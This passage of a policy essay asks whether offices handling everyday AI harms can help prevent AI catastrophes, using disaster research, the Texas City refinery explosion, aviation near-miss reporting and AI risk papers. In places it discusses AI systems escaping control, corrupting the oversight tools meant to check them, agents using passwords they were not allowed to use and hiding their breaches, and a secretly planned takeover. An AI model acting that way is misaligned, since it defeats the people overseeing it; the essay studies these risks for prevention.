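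Two of these five problems are on Quarantelli's list of differences between a disaster and a catastrophe. International help was scarce because every country needed it, and politics took over because national leaders were directly involved. An epidemic confined to one city would cause neither problem to the same degree, while a hurricane that hit every country at once would cause both. Peleg and colleagues blamed the type of hazard for difficulties that came at least partly from its size. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that capacity fails to carry over to a catastrophe more than the claim that different hazards need different plans.

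Penta, Kendra and colleagues (2021) defended the all-hazards approach in *A disaster by any other name*. They checked whether six claims from research on earlier disasters were also true of the pandemic. The claims were that officials manage pandemics like other disasters, that responders have to improvise, that people behave in similar ways, that supplies and volunteers cause the same logistical problems, that medical care runs into similar difficulties, and that the response itself can do harm. They drew mainly on the *New York Times*, along with CNN and a collection of more than 7,000 documents.

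They found parallels for all six. At least thirteen American medical schools let students graduate early to help, just as responders bend rules in other disasters. Hospitals published rules about which donated masks they would accept. Unneeded donations are also a familiar problem after hurricanes. So many medical workers volunteered in New York that checking their credentials and assigning them to hospitals became a bottleneck.

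However, the method was likely to find similarities. Penta and colleagues searched the documents for terms they had already linked to the all-hazards approach, such as "incident command system" and "emergency operations center". Documents that contain these terms show that officials used the same tools as in other disasters, but not that the tools worked. The reviews that organisations write after a disaster might have helped to answer that, but Penta and colleagues acknowledged that these weren't yet available and said later research should use them.

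Savitt and Montano looked at whether the tools worked and reached a much less favourable view. They say the Incident Command System and the wider national system it belongs to had a record of falling short in catastrophes. During the pandemic, some agencies had no training in the command system or had not agreed to use it, which made the response less effective. The usual influx of help from neighbouring communities never came, because for the first time every state and local emergency management agency was responding at once. Maryland's governor had the National Guard protect the state's medical supplies because he feared the federal government would take them.

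Savitt and Montano conclude that COVID-19 fits the definition of a catastrophe better than that of a disaster, though imperfectly. It left buildings standing and most local leaders in their jobs, and it lasted for years. Infections came in waves, so agencies had a chance to correct their mistakes between waves. Savitt and Montano think researchers should either widen the category or add a new one. *Pennsylvania’s COVID-19 Response vs. Homeland Security Frameworks and Research* similarly concludes that the state had not yet fully adjusted from preparing for disasters to preparing for catastrophes.

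The strongest argument in Penta and colleagues' paper is about practice. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which travellers brought a new influenza virus from China, the virus spread rapidly, and protective equipment ran short. The scenario was close to what happened a few months later. Participants couldn't tell whether the health department or FEMA was in charge, because two presidential directives conflicted on this. They were also unsure whether the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, covered a pandemic. When the real pandemic came, the health department led at first, and FEMA took over in late March 2020.

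Penta and colleagues blame the separate plans. Officials seldom used them, so they didn't find the faults until it was too late, and fell back on the systems they used for other disasters. This is a good reason to distrust a special AI catastrophe plan that officials would rarely use. But the faults that the Crimson Contagion exercise exposed were contradictions between documents, which officials could have fixed afterward by rewriting the directives, without merging anything.

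Penta and colleagues also narrow their claim. They say the all-hazards approach is for emergency managers, who decide which organisations should be involved and find the supplies they need. Emergency managers don't dig people out of collapsed buildings or put patients on ventilators. On this reading, one office could coordinate the response to a pandemic, an earthquake and an AI-related attack, but it would still need specialists to do the work, and coordination alone would not supply them.

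COVID-19 offers some evidence for both sides. The response suffered because public health and emergency management had planned separately, which favours joint planning between bodies that will have to face the same catastrophe. But familiar systems struggled when every place needed help at once, which is evidence against relying on everyday practice alone. Neither result shows that countries with better everyday regulation did better in the pandemic, which premise 2 requires.

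### Planning for the worst case first

Because capacity built on small events may not work in large ones, a government could plan for the worst event it can imagine and use part of the resulting capacity for smaller ones. Savitt and Montano point out that governments generally prepare for disasters rather than catastrophes, and that disaster researchers have warned that a response will fail if officials treat a catastrophe like a disaster.

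Boyd and Wilson (2025) examined a draft New Zealand government briefing on resilience to long-term hazards. They welcomed its emphasis on looking ahead, but criticised it for concentrating on familiar local natural hazards. It left out large-scale nuclear conflict, large volcanic eruptions with global effects, and bioengineered pandemics. In 1972, Dynes and colleagues gave American towns nearly the opposite advice, telling planners not to dwell on scenarios with 10,000 casualties. Both could be right, because a town can seldom do much about a nuclear war on the other side of the world, while a national government can store food and fuel in case trade stops.

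Scaling down works best for equipment and buildings. A laboratory that can process 100,000 samples a day in a pandemic can also process 500 after a case of food poisoning, and emergency radios work in small floods as well as big ones. It works less well for rules and habits. Medical staff who rationed care on a quiet night, as they must in a mass-casualty event, would harm patients for no reason.

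An AI regulator designed around the worst case would have a similar problem. It might need the power to shut down a dangerous model before hearing the company's objections. If it used that power against every employer whose software looked biased, it would put some firms out of business by mistake, and a court would probably stop it. So it would need two sets of rules, and staff would have to know which set applied. Police forces and hospitals manage this, but they practise using both sets of rules.

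The worst case also happens too rarely to give staff much practice. Penta and colleagues quote the sociologists Lee Clarke and Charles Perrow, who argued that organisations' plans are very successful only if the problems they plan for recur fairly regularly. They also cite Clarke's point that plans can be more fictitious than real, because having a plan makes an organisation look competent. A government can write an impressive plan for an AI catastrophe without having anyone who could carry it out.

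China has chosen a single scale for AI incidents, from minor to the most serious. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI emergencies, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The same four phases apply to every incident: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

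The arrangement looks like the shared-capacity argument in practice, but Zhang and colleagues think China has done much less about the upper end of the scale. They say current measures deal mainly with content and security problems, and preparedness for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. Defining a severity level is far cheaper than providing the people and tools to deal with it, so a single scale can hide a lack of capacity at the upper end.

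### Pooling catastrophes with one another

Another option is to apply the all-hazards idea only to the largest risks. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Sepasspour's report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposes that governments handle catastrophic risks together. Sepasspour worked in the Australian prime minister's department before he co-founded Global Shield, which campaigns for this kind of policy, so he is an advocate as well as an analyst.

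He suggests two kinds of policy. Overarching policy manages catastrophic risks as a set, for example through one national risk assessment, shared rules for monitoring and warning, and common plans for response and recovery. Cross-cutting policy deals with an area that several risks affect, such as health care, infrastructure or foreign relations. For example, making its food supply more robust would better prepare a country for a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption and a severe pandemic.

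Sepasspour's *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adds that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and advanced technologies share causes such as geopolitical competition and economic growth. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, similarly assesses AI together with nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) finds that current systems are ill-equipped for global worst cases and treats AI as one of the main factors.

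Applied to AI, this would put the people who prepare for an AI catastrophe in the same office as those who prepare for pandemics and nuclear war, and leave hiring complaints with labour regulators. It fits Quarantelli's position better than bundling does, because it shares capacity across different types of hazard of similar size.

The proposal also has weaknesses. Sepasspour argues from experience with ordinary disasters that pooling will be more efficient and effective. Too few global catastrophes have occurred to test this, so he too is extending a finding about disasters to an untested scale. An office that deals only with catastrophes would also have few real events to learn from, which is the problem Penta and colleagues identified with separate pandemic plans.

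The risks on the list also differ in ways that matter for prevention. RAND expects the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant, but finds that catastrophic risk overall has been increasing. AI companies can change how they develop a model, and a government can require them to, whereas no regulation can stop a supervolcano from erupting. Pooling therefore makes most sense for the response after an event, when people need food, medical care and reliable information whatever the cause. On prevention, an AI specialist probably has more to discuss with someone who regulates biological laboratories than with someone who tracks asteroids.

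### The six differences in an AI catastrophe

People who write about AI do not all mean the same thing by "catastrophe". Zhang and colleagues mean loss of life, mass injury or loss of property at least as great as in a major natural disaster. They say the threshold could be dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and that their definition matches the one in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Most events of that size would leave hospitals open and officials at work, so Quarantelli would have called them disasters or even emergencies. A law about "catastrophic" AI risk may therefore cover many events where everyday capacity would still be useful. The case for shared institutions is stronger for these events than for one that overwhelms a whole country.

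*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) offers the US government three scenarios that are closer to what Quarantelli meant by a catastrophe. In the first, a company uses AI to automate its own AI research until it loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever has them run it. In the third, somebody bypasses the safeguards of a publicly released model and uses it to develop a biological weapon. Wasil and colleagues stress that these scenarios are illustrations. The scenarios also rest on assumptions that AI researchers dispute, such as that AI could speed up its own development very rapidly, but they are detailed enough to compare with Quarantelli's list.

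**Damaged bases.** A biological weapon would leave most buildings standing, as COVID-19 did. The loss-of-control scenario is closer to a disaster that damages responders' bases. By the time the company is in trouble, earlier versions of the same AI system have designed most of the security and oversight tools meant to control it. If the system is working against the company, those tools may be unreliable. That could be worse than a flooded police station because the damage may be harder to see.

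**Officials can't do their usual work.** In the same scenario, the company's safety staff ask for a slowdown and its leaders refuse. Fewer researchers then understand the experiments as time goes on. A regulator used to sending questions to a company's compliance department would be asking people who no longer know the answers. Wasil and colleagues say the federal government should halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts within 48 hours. Quarantelli saw the same move towards outside leadership after hurricanes, and friction is just as likely here.

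Whether neighbours can help depends on the scenario. If one company loses control of one system, engineers from other companies might be able to help. In a pandemic, other countries would need the same vaccines. If a foreign state has stolen a model's weights, that state may be one of the neighbours that would otherwise help.

**Everyday life stops.** A severe pandemic could close schools and workplaces across the world. But the day after someone steals a model's weights, schools open and trains run as usual, and a loss of control might go unnoticed from outside for weeks. Much of the help in disasters, such as volunteers arriving and hospitals calling in extra staff, starts because people can see that something is wrong, so it would not start without visible damage.

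**Media coverage.** Rumours would be a serious problem in an AI-assisted pandemic, as they were during COVID-19. In the theft scenario the problem might instead be too little coverage, because the government may keep the theft secret. Journalists could report nothing at the time when public pressure might have made a difference.

National politics sets catastrophes apart from disasters in all three scenarios. Wasil and colleagues expect the President and senior national security advisers to make the main decisions after a loss of control. They think the United States would probably nationalise advanced AI development and try to reach an arrangement with other major countries, above all China. The work of a complaints office would not prepare its staff for that.

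An AI catastrophe might therefore lack the most obvious features of Katrina and still have the features that make organisations fail. The pathogen scenario most resembles a catastrophe that emergency managers already know, and most of the response would be the same as for any other pandemic. They have no good precedent for the other two scenarios.

### When the harm cannot be undone

However, response may not be the most important task. Wasil and colleagues write that once someone has stolen a model's weights, the weights "cannot be 'unreleased'". The government would have few options left, so they think most of its preparation for theft should go into prevention. Zhang and colleagues also put prevention first, comparing their proposals to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes, which reduce losses once a building is burning.

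Quarantelli's list is less relevant to prevention. He believed that the difference between disasters and catastrophes also mattered for mitigation, but to save space he concentrated on the period from just before the impact to the start of the recovery. Five of his six differences describe what happens after a community has been hit. Before then, offices are open, staff are at work and other governments can help. An inspector who visits an AI company to prevent a catastrophe works under much the same normal conditions as an inspector who is checking for discrimination.

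Two of the difficulties remain even when nothing has happened yet. National leaders would probably make the decision to stop a leading company's most advanced model. And if a company depends on AI to check its AI, the checks can become unreliable long before an emergency.

Wasil and colleagues recommend ten measures, most of them for detecting and preparing for threats. The table lists all ten and roughly compares them with what an office for everyday AI complaints might already do.

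| Measure that Wasil and colleagues recommend | Closest everyday equivalent | What the everyday version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interviews with staff at frontier AI companies | Interviews during an investigation | A search for early signs, before anyone has complained |
| A hotline with AI security experts | A complaints line | Staff who can recognise a security emergency |
| Auditors based inside the companies | Audits of hiring software | A permanent presence and access to secret information |
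| An AI emergency preparedness unit | None | Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and a direct line to security advisers |
| More expertise and awareness of threats | Technical training | Practice in working out how an attacker would use a model |
| Plans for particular scenarios, with agreed triggers | A procedure for suspending faulty software | Triggers that work before there is a victim |
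| Regular drills | Practice at reversing a software update | Participants from several departments and companies |
| Protection of model weights | Checks on how companies protect personal data | Defences against a foreign intelligence service |
| A clearer division of duties between agencies | Agreements on which regulator takes which complaint | Authority in a crisis that affects several departments |
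| International coordination | Contacts between consumer regulators | Talks between rival states |

Nine of the ten have some everyday equivalent, which supports sharing more than the literature on responding to catastrophes does. Everyday interviews, hotlines and audits use many of the same skills, so an investigator who can get an honest answer from an engineer would be useful to either kind of office. The gaps are larger for weight security and diplomacy, where the intelligence services and the foreign ministry already have more relevant experience than a complaints office could build.

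The difference raised most often is timing. A complaints office starts work when someone reports a harm, while preventing a catastrophe means acting when the company can still reasonably say that nobody has been harmed. Zhang and colleagues want companies to commit in advance to adopting particular safety measures if tests show that a model has passed a dangerous threshold. A regulator would then have to enforce that commitment based on a test result, without evidence that anyone had been harmed.

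Some everyday regulation already works this way. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. Providers must show, among other things, that their models avoid discrimination. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks. Adding a test to an existing mandatory assessment is a much smaller step than turning a complaints office into a security agency. A regulator that approves products before release therefore looks like a better partner for prevention than one that deals with harm afterwards.

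Even a regulator of this kind would have trouble learning whether its decisions about catastrophic risk were right. People complain when it approves a biased model, so it can correct the test, but if it approves a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the mistake may not become apparent for years, when it may be too late to prevent the harm. Its staff could learn from smaller failures, but only if those failures have the same causes as the large one they are trying to prevent.

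## Whether small harms and catastrophes have the same causes

Accidents with many victims are rare, so people who try to prevent them have long studied small accidents instead. A chemical plant may run for decades without an explosion, while its workers cut their hands every month. If cuts and explosions had the same causes, managers could learn to prevent explosions by studying the cuts. Supporters of shared AI institutions hope that an office that investigates biased software and harmful chatbots will likewise learn to prevent an AI catastrophe.

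This part of premise 2 could be true in two ways. A catastrophe might come from the same faults as everyday harms, or everyday harms might help cause it. Industrial-safety researchers have debated the first possibility for more than ninety years, while recent writers on AI have mostly argued for the second.

### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, of the American insurer Travelers, published a book on preventing industrial accidents. He concluded from thousands of accident reports that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the tip. Frank Bird, another American safety specialist, produced a similar triangle in 1969 from about 1.7 million reports. Its bottom layer is near misses, events that could have hurt someone but did not.

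The triangle combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the ratio of minor to major accidents stays roughly fixed. The second, known as the common-cause hypothesis, is that accidents at every level of severity have the same causes, and that luck largely determines how severe each one is. Suppose a cable lies across the top of a staircase. One worker trips on it and catches the rail, another bruises a knee, and a third falls down the stairs and dies. Removing the cable would have prevented all three accidents, so investigating a minor injury may prevent a death.

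The example works because the same cable causes all three accidents. In later editions of his book, Heinrich applied his ratio to accidents of the same kind involving the same person. Many managers used it more loosely, adding up all the injuries on a site and treating the total as a measure of how close the site was to a disaster.

A hypothetical plant shows how that can go wrong. It has 1,000 incidents a year, made up of 980 slips and falls and 20 overfilled tanks. Slips never cause explosions, but one overfilled tank in 200 does, so the plant can expect an explosion about every ten years. Managers buy better shoes, which halves the slips to 490, but they also cut maintenance, and overfilled tanks double to 40. Total incidents fall 47% to 530, and the managers may well be rewarded for it, even though the plant can now expect an explosion about every five years.

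Heinrich's evidence was also weaker than his precise figures suggest. Supervisors wrote the accident reports and generally blamed the worker without looking for deeper causes. If they recorded carelessness as the cause of both a cut finger and a death, the two accidents would seem to have the same cause whether or not they did.

### The refinery with improving injury rates

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a processing unit when a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons. The pressure rose too high, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and a series of explosions followed. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. Many of the victims were in or near work trailers close to the stack.

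At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, visited all five of BP's American refineries, interviewed and surveyed staff, and had consultants review how each site managed dangerous processes.

The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and similar conditions that can end in a fire, explosion or toxic release. Good boots and handrails prevent falls, but preventing an explosion takes working alarms and regular inspections of pipes and valves.

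BP greatly improved its injury rates in the years before the explosion, and it also relied mainly on those rates to judge process safety. The Baker Panel found that this gave the company "a false sense of confidence". BP's system for personal safety was relatively effective, but all five refineries had significant weaknesses in process safety.

At BP, the same executives and workforce did well on one kind of safety and badly on the other, which counts against the view that a good safety culture protects against everything. The study of Israeli hospitals discussed earlier had left open a similar possibility, that good directors make a hospital ready for every kind of emergency.

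The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating on sites with high injury rates. It carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005, according to a Board investigator in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. An AI regulator could easily repeat this. If it chose inspections by counting complaints, it would visit firms with millions of customers and might never visit a laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers.

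The Baker Panel's findings have limits. BP paid for the review, and under its charter, the panel was not to duplicate the Board's search for the causes of the explosion. The panel showed that injury rates were a misleading measure of process safety, but not that a better measure would have prevented the explosion. It said that other companies also judged process safety by injury rates, and they presumably did so for years without a disaster.

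Texas City did have small incidents that could have served as warnings. The Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), described eight earlier releases of flammable material from the same vent system and found that BP had not properly investigated them. The Baker Panel thought BP's procedures probably led to under-reporting of near misses. It recommended tracking both lagging indicators, which count failures such as leaks, and leading indicators, which show whether safeguards are being maintained, such as the number of overdue inspections.

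### What larger data sets show

In *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004), Wright and van der Schaaf argued that earlier tests of the common-cause hypothesis had confused it with the claim about fixed ratios. A constant ratio does not show a common cause, because two unrelated types of accident can each occur at a steady rate. Wright and van der Schaaf compared the causes of British railway incidents that ended in injury or death, in damage, or in a near miss. Only three of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions across these groups. That gives the hypothesis fairly good support within one industry.

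*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that sites with more low-severity injuries were more likely to have a death. It doesn't show that minor injuries also predict explosions that kill dozens, because such explosions are too rare to test this even in a data set of this size.

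Bellamy (2015) looked at about 23,000 Dutch workplace accidents in *Exploring the relationship between major hazard, fatal and non-fatal accidents through outcomes and causes*. She concluded that frequent small accidents can help explain large ones, as long as both involve the same hazard. Small leaks could therefore help explain a large leak, but sprained ankles could not. Her conclusion fits both the railway results and Texas City.

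### Why aviation's near misses were useful

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

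In response, the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and hazards to NASA in confidence, and experienced aviation staff read the reports and send out alerts. Nobody knows how many crashes this has prevented, but the United near miss is good evidence that a minor event can reveal a fatal hazard in time for someone to act on it.

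The United near miss was useful because it involved the same hazard as the crash. Both crews made the same mistake, and only their height above the ground differed. Slips at a refinery are a different hazard from an overfilled tower, so a thousand reports of slips would not have revealed the danger of overfilling. Aviation staff also read the reports to find out what went wrong, whereas BP's managers looked at the injury rate and took a fall in it as good news. A rise in the number of aviation reports may only mean that pilots trust the system.

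Texas City and aviation therefore both support studying small events that could have become disasters. The eight earlier releases at Texas City were more like the United near miss than like the injuries BP counted. Safety staff could have learned from them if they had investigated each one.

Aviation also benefits from repetition. Many crews fly the same approach, so a confusing procedure is likely to cause several near misses before it kills anyone. Similarly, a flaw in a popular chatbot may appear in thousands of conversations. If only a company's own staff use its newest model, there is no such repeated public use, and the model's first serious failure may come before anyone outside the company has seen a small one.

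### When everyday harms help to cause the catastrophe

Some writers on AI think that everyday harms can help cause a catastrophe as well as reveal its causes. Earlier papers made the more general claim that present and future AI harms are connected. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones a mistake. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels mix up separate questions, such as how capable the systems are and how extreme or certain their effects will be. Both papers were mainly about how researchers should set priorities. Later writers have tried to describe how everyday harms would lead to a catastrophe.

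In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, and typically happens because a system far more intelligent than humans pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

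Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-made propaganda has left the public unable to agree on basic facts, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable markets then collapse, and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

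The scenario supports the accumulative route less than it first appears to, because its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. Earlier in the paper, Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, but she does not illustrate that case.

Kasirzadeh also answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That is true, but COVID-19 killed around 0.1% of the world's population, according to a 2023 UN report on global hazards that the International Science Council helped to write, and societies recovered. The pandemic showed that a crisis can spread quickly, but it didn't show that the damage would be permanent. The other objection is that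 nobody can track so many small effects. She replies that regulators could build systems to watch for critical thresholds, but she leaves finding those thresholds to later work. Until someone finds them, regulators can't tell whether a run of bad events is a sign of accumulating harm or just bad luck.

Bales (2025) describes a similar three-step route in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact and become much worse together than the sum of their separate effects, and the result causes or amounts to a catastrophe.

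The extra damage comes mainly from what the harms do to society's ability to respond. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Constant attacks and accidents use up the money and staff that officials need for other problems, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Wealthy people can buy protection from the harm, so the people with the most power have little reason to stop it.
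- Disinformation makes it harder for the public to agree that a problem exists.

A society weakened in these ways might let a small group take lasting control, or hand over so many decisions to AI that no human could take them back. It would also be less able to resist an AI system that tried to seize power.

Bales's reason for dealing with everyday harms differs from the one in Heinrich's triangle, where a bruised knee doesn't cause the fatal fall, so treating the knee won't prevent it. For Bales, each small harm adds to the burden on society, so a fraud office that does its job well leaves society better able to cope with something worse. The office would help prevent a catastrophe even if its staff learned nothing about AI.

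However, Bales claims only that the route is plausible enough to study. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong, and leaves aside ways AI might strengthen governments or improve cyber defence. He also accepts that one harm can reduce others, for example if a dramatic accident led to stricter rules. Nobody has yet measured which interactions dominate.

It also matters which everyday harms contribute to catastrophe. Besides weapons, Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, accidents, falling wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. He does not list discrimination separately, although he says the list is incomplete. Kasirzadeh includes discriminatory profiling in her scenario, but only as part of a wider loss of rights, and she notes that not every social risk could become existential. An office that handles hiring complaints would have little influence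 over wages or monopolies, which finance ministries and competition authorities oversee. These arguments therefore support strong everyday institutions in general more than they support giving the complaints office a role in preventing catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh proposes one framework with separate tiers for decisive and accumulative risks, rather than a single agency. For decisive risks she wants central control, with international monitoring like that used to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole system.

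The UN report on global hazards gives another reason to be selective. It surveyed experts about 302 recognised hazards and identified only ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It treated AI separately, as a process that can create other hazards or make them worse. The number ten is imprecise because it rests on expert judgements about events that mostly haven't happened. But if most hazards stay small, watching all of them equally closely would waste a lot of effort.

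### Catastrophes without a trail of small harms

The strongest reason to doubt that small harms and catastrophes have the same causes is that some catastrophes may have no everyday version. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six risks on seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm and how direct the path to it is. With chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a person intends the harm, the model performs well, and the path to harm is direct. With a gradual loss of control, nobody intends the harm, many systems contribute to it, and feedback between them makes the path hard to trace.

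Chin doesn't discuss whether small harms come before catastrophes, but his historical comparison, the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, suggests why they might not. The attack killed five people and infected 17 others. The attacker grew, dried and stored the spores before mailing them, and none of those steps harmed anyone who could have reported it. Similarly, a model that gives accurate advice on making a pathogen isn't malfunctioning, and the user who gets the advice has no reason to complain.

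An office that learned only from victims would have nothing to investigate until an attack made people ill. Preparation for an attack can leave earlier traces, such as unusual purchases of laboratory equipment or requests that a chatbot refuses, but AI companies and police are much more likely than a complaints office to see these signs of an attempt.

Everyday harms can still make such an attack easier or worse. Bales suggests that AI-enabled cyberattacks might spread the knowledge needed to make weapons. A pathogen would also do more harm if the public had stopped believing official warnings. Reducing fraud and disinformation could remove one source of help or limit the damage, but the attacker could still get advice from the model itself.

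A sudden takeover by an AI system might be even harder to anticipate. Chin compares it to the 1973 coup in Chile, which the military planned in secret, and notes that an AI system might show few signs of its plans beforehand. If so, years without incidents would be weak evidence of safety. The Baker Panel gave companies a similar warning about years without a process accident, adding that "People can forget to be afraid."

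### Five AI harms compared

Whether an office can learn about catastrophes from everyday cases depends on whether the two share a mechanism, meaning the same fault or method of attack. The table compares five everyday harms with a possible catastrophe for each. The answers are rough judgements based on the accident research and AI papers above.

| Everyday harm | What goes wrong | Possible catastrophe | Same mechanism? |
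|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | The software follows a poor measure of a good employee | AI systems run much of the economy by poor measures of human welfare | Partly, for slow catastrophes |
| Chatbot harm to a vulnerable user | Safeguards fail during a conversation | The same safeguards fail for someone who wants a weapon | Sometimes |
| Fraud | A criminal uses AI to deceive people | An attacker uses AI to deceive staff at a power company | Mostly |
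| An agent exceeds its instructions | The agent takes steps that nobody authorised | A much more capable system escapes human control | Yes, if it got round a limit |
| Weapons assistance | A model gives useful advice to an attacker | The attacker causes mass casualties | No everyday harm to compare |

Biased hiring has more in common with catastrophe than the usual examples suggest, because both can result from software that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a company trains software to pick applicants who resemble people it promoted in the past. If past managers mostly promoted men, the software may mark down women who would do the job well. Bales worries about the same problem on a larger scale, where AI systems might maximise something easy to measure, such as economic output, and neglect human wellbeing. The link is narrow, though, because an investigator who checks only whether the company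 rejected too many women may never examine the software's goal, and the case would teach her nothing about weapons.

Chatbot harm is harder to classify because it can have several causes. Suppose a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to hurt himself. If the safeguards weakened over a long conversation, the same weakness might let a patient user get advice on making a toxin, and fixing it would help with both. If the chatbot had learned to agree with whatever users told it, the office would learn about manipulation and dependence instead. If the company had never written a rule about self-harm, the office might learn nothing about the company's rules on toxins. The complaint would look the same in all three cases, so the office would have to find out which fault caused the harm.

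Fraud has the clearest link to large cyberattacks. Bales notes that language models can already help with phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted sender to get a password or install harmful software. A message that tricks a pensioner out of her savings uses much the same method as one that tricks an engineer into giving an attacker access to a power grid. Some attacks fall between these two in scale, such as WannaCry in 2017, which disrupted the UK's National Health Service and cost £92 million. That makes fraud more like aviation than like the slips at a refinery. The main difference between small and large attacks is who carries them out. A criminal wants money and usually picks easy targets, while a hostile state may spend months on one well-defended target.

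When AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, exceed their instructions, the important question is how. Chin distinguishes harm that comes from a model's failures from harm that comes from its abilities. An agent that deletes a customer's files because it misread a folder name has made a mistake that better models may avoid. An agent that finishes a task by using a password it found and wasn't supposed to use has deliberately got round a limit, and that behaviour could become more dangerous as agents become more capable. According to OpenAI, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. A consumer office would probably classify both the deleted files and the stolen password as faulty products, but the second deserves far more attention from anyone worried about losing control of AI.

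Even that evidence includes only the small breaches that agents didn't hide well enough. If more capable agents hide their actions better, a growing share of recorded cases will come from less capable ones, and a fall in reports could mean either that agents behave better or that they are harder to catch.

Everyday harms are least useful as evidence about catastrophic risk in the case of weapons assistance. Researchers disagree about how much today's language models help, and Chin cites evidence on both sides. Waiting for minor cases to settle the question would be a bad plan, because a failed attempt may never come to light and a successful one could kill thousands. In practice, the evidence has to come from testing the models and checking what people have asked them to do.

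## What sharing saves and what it costs

The people who can test an advanced model for help with weapons are scarce and expensive, so a government has good reason to look for savings in the services that support them. Premise 3 is that shared institutions save money and win wider support, and premise 4 is that sharing doesn't draw staff away from the rarer task. Nobody seems to have compared the accounts of a joint AI office with those of two separate ones. Simple models with invented numbers can show which facts matter most, but not whether a merger would be worthwhile.

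### Common costs

Suppose a country has two offices, one for everyday AI harms and one for catastrophic AI risk. Each spends S a year on specialists and C on common functions such as a reporting line, lawyers, records and computers. Together they cost 2C + 2S. A merged office pays for one set of common functions, plus kC to adapt them to the second task, for example by adding secure rooms for secret intelligence. It still needs all the specialists, so the merger saves C(1 − k) a year.

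If the catastrophe specialists end up spending a share d of their time on complaints, the merged office loses d × S of catastrophe work. The merger is still a net gain as long as d stays below C(1 − k) / S.

With C at £10 million, k at 0.4 and S at £20 million, the two offices cost £60 million and the merged one costs £54 million. The saving is £6 million, so the break-even point is 6/20, or 30%. The merger would pay if the specialists lost one day a week to complaints, but not if they lost two. The result changes a lot with the inputs:

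| Common costs, C (£m) | Cost of adapting them, k | Specialists, S (£m) | Saving (£m) | Break-even diversion, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 120% |

The second row shows the case where common functions need a lot of rebuilding to handle catastrophes. Carry-over therefore affects the savings as well as the quality of the work, so someone who doubts premise 2 should also expect less from premise 3. In the third row, most of the office's staff are specialists, so there is little to share.

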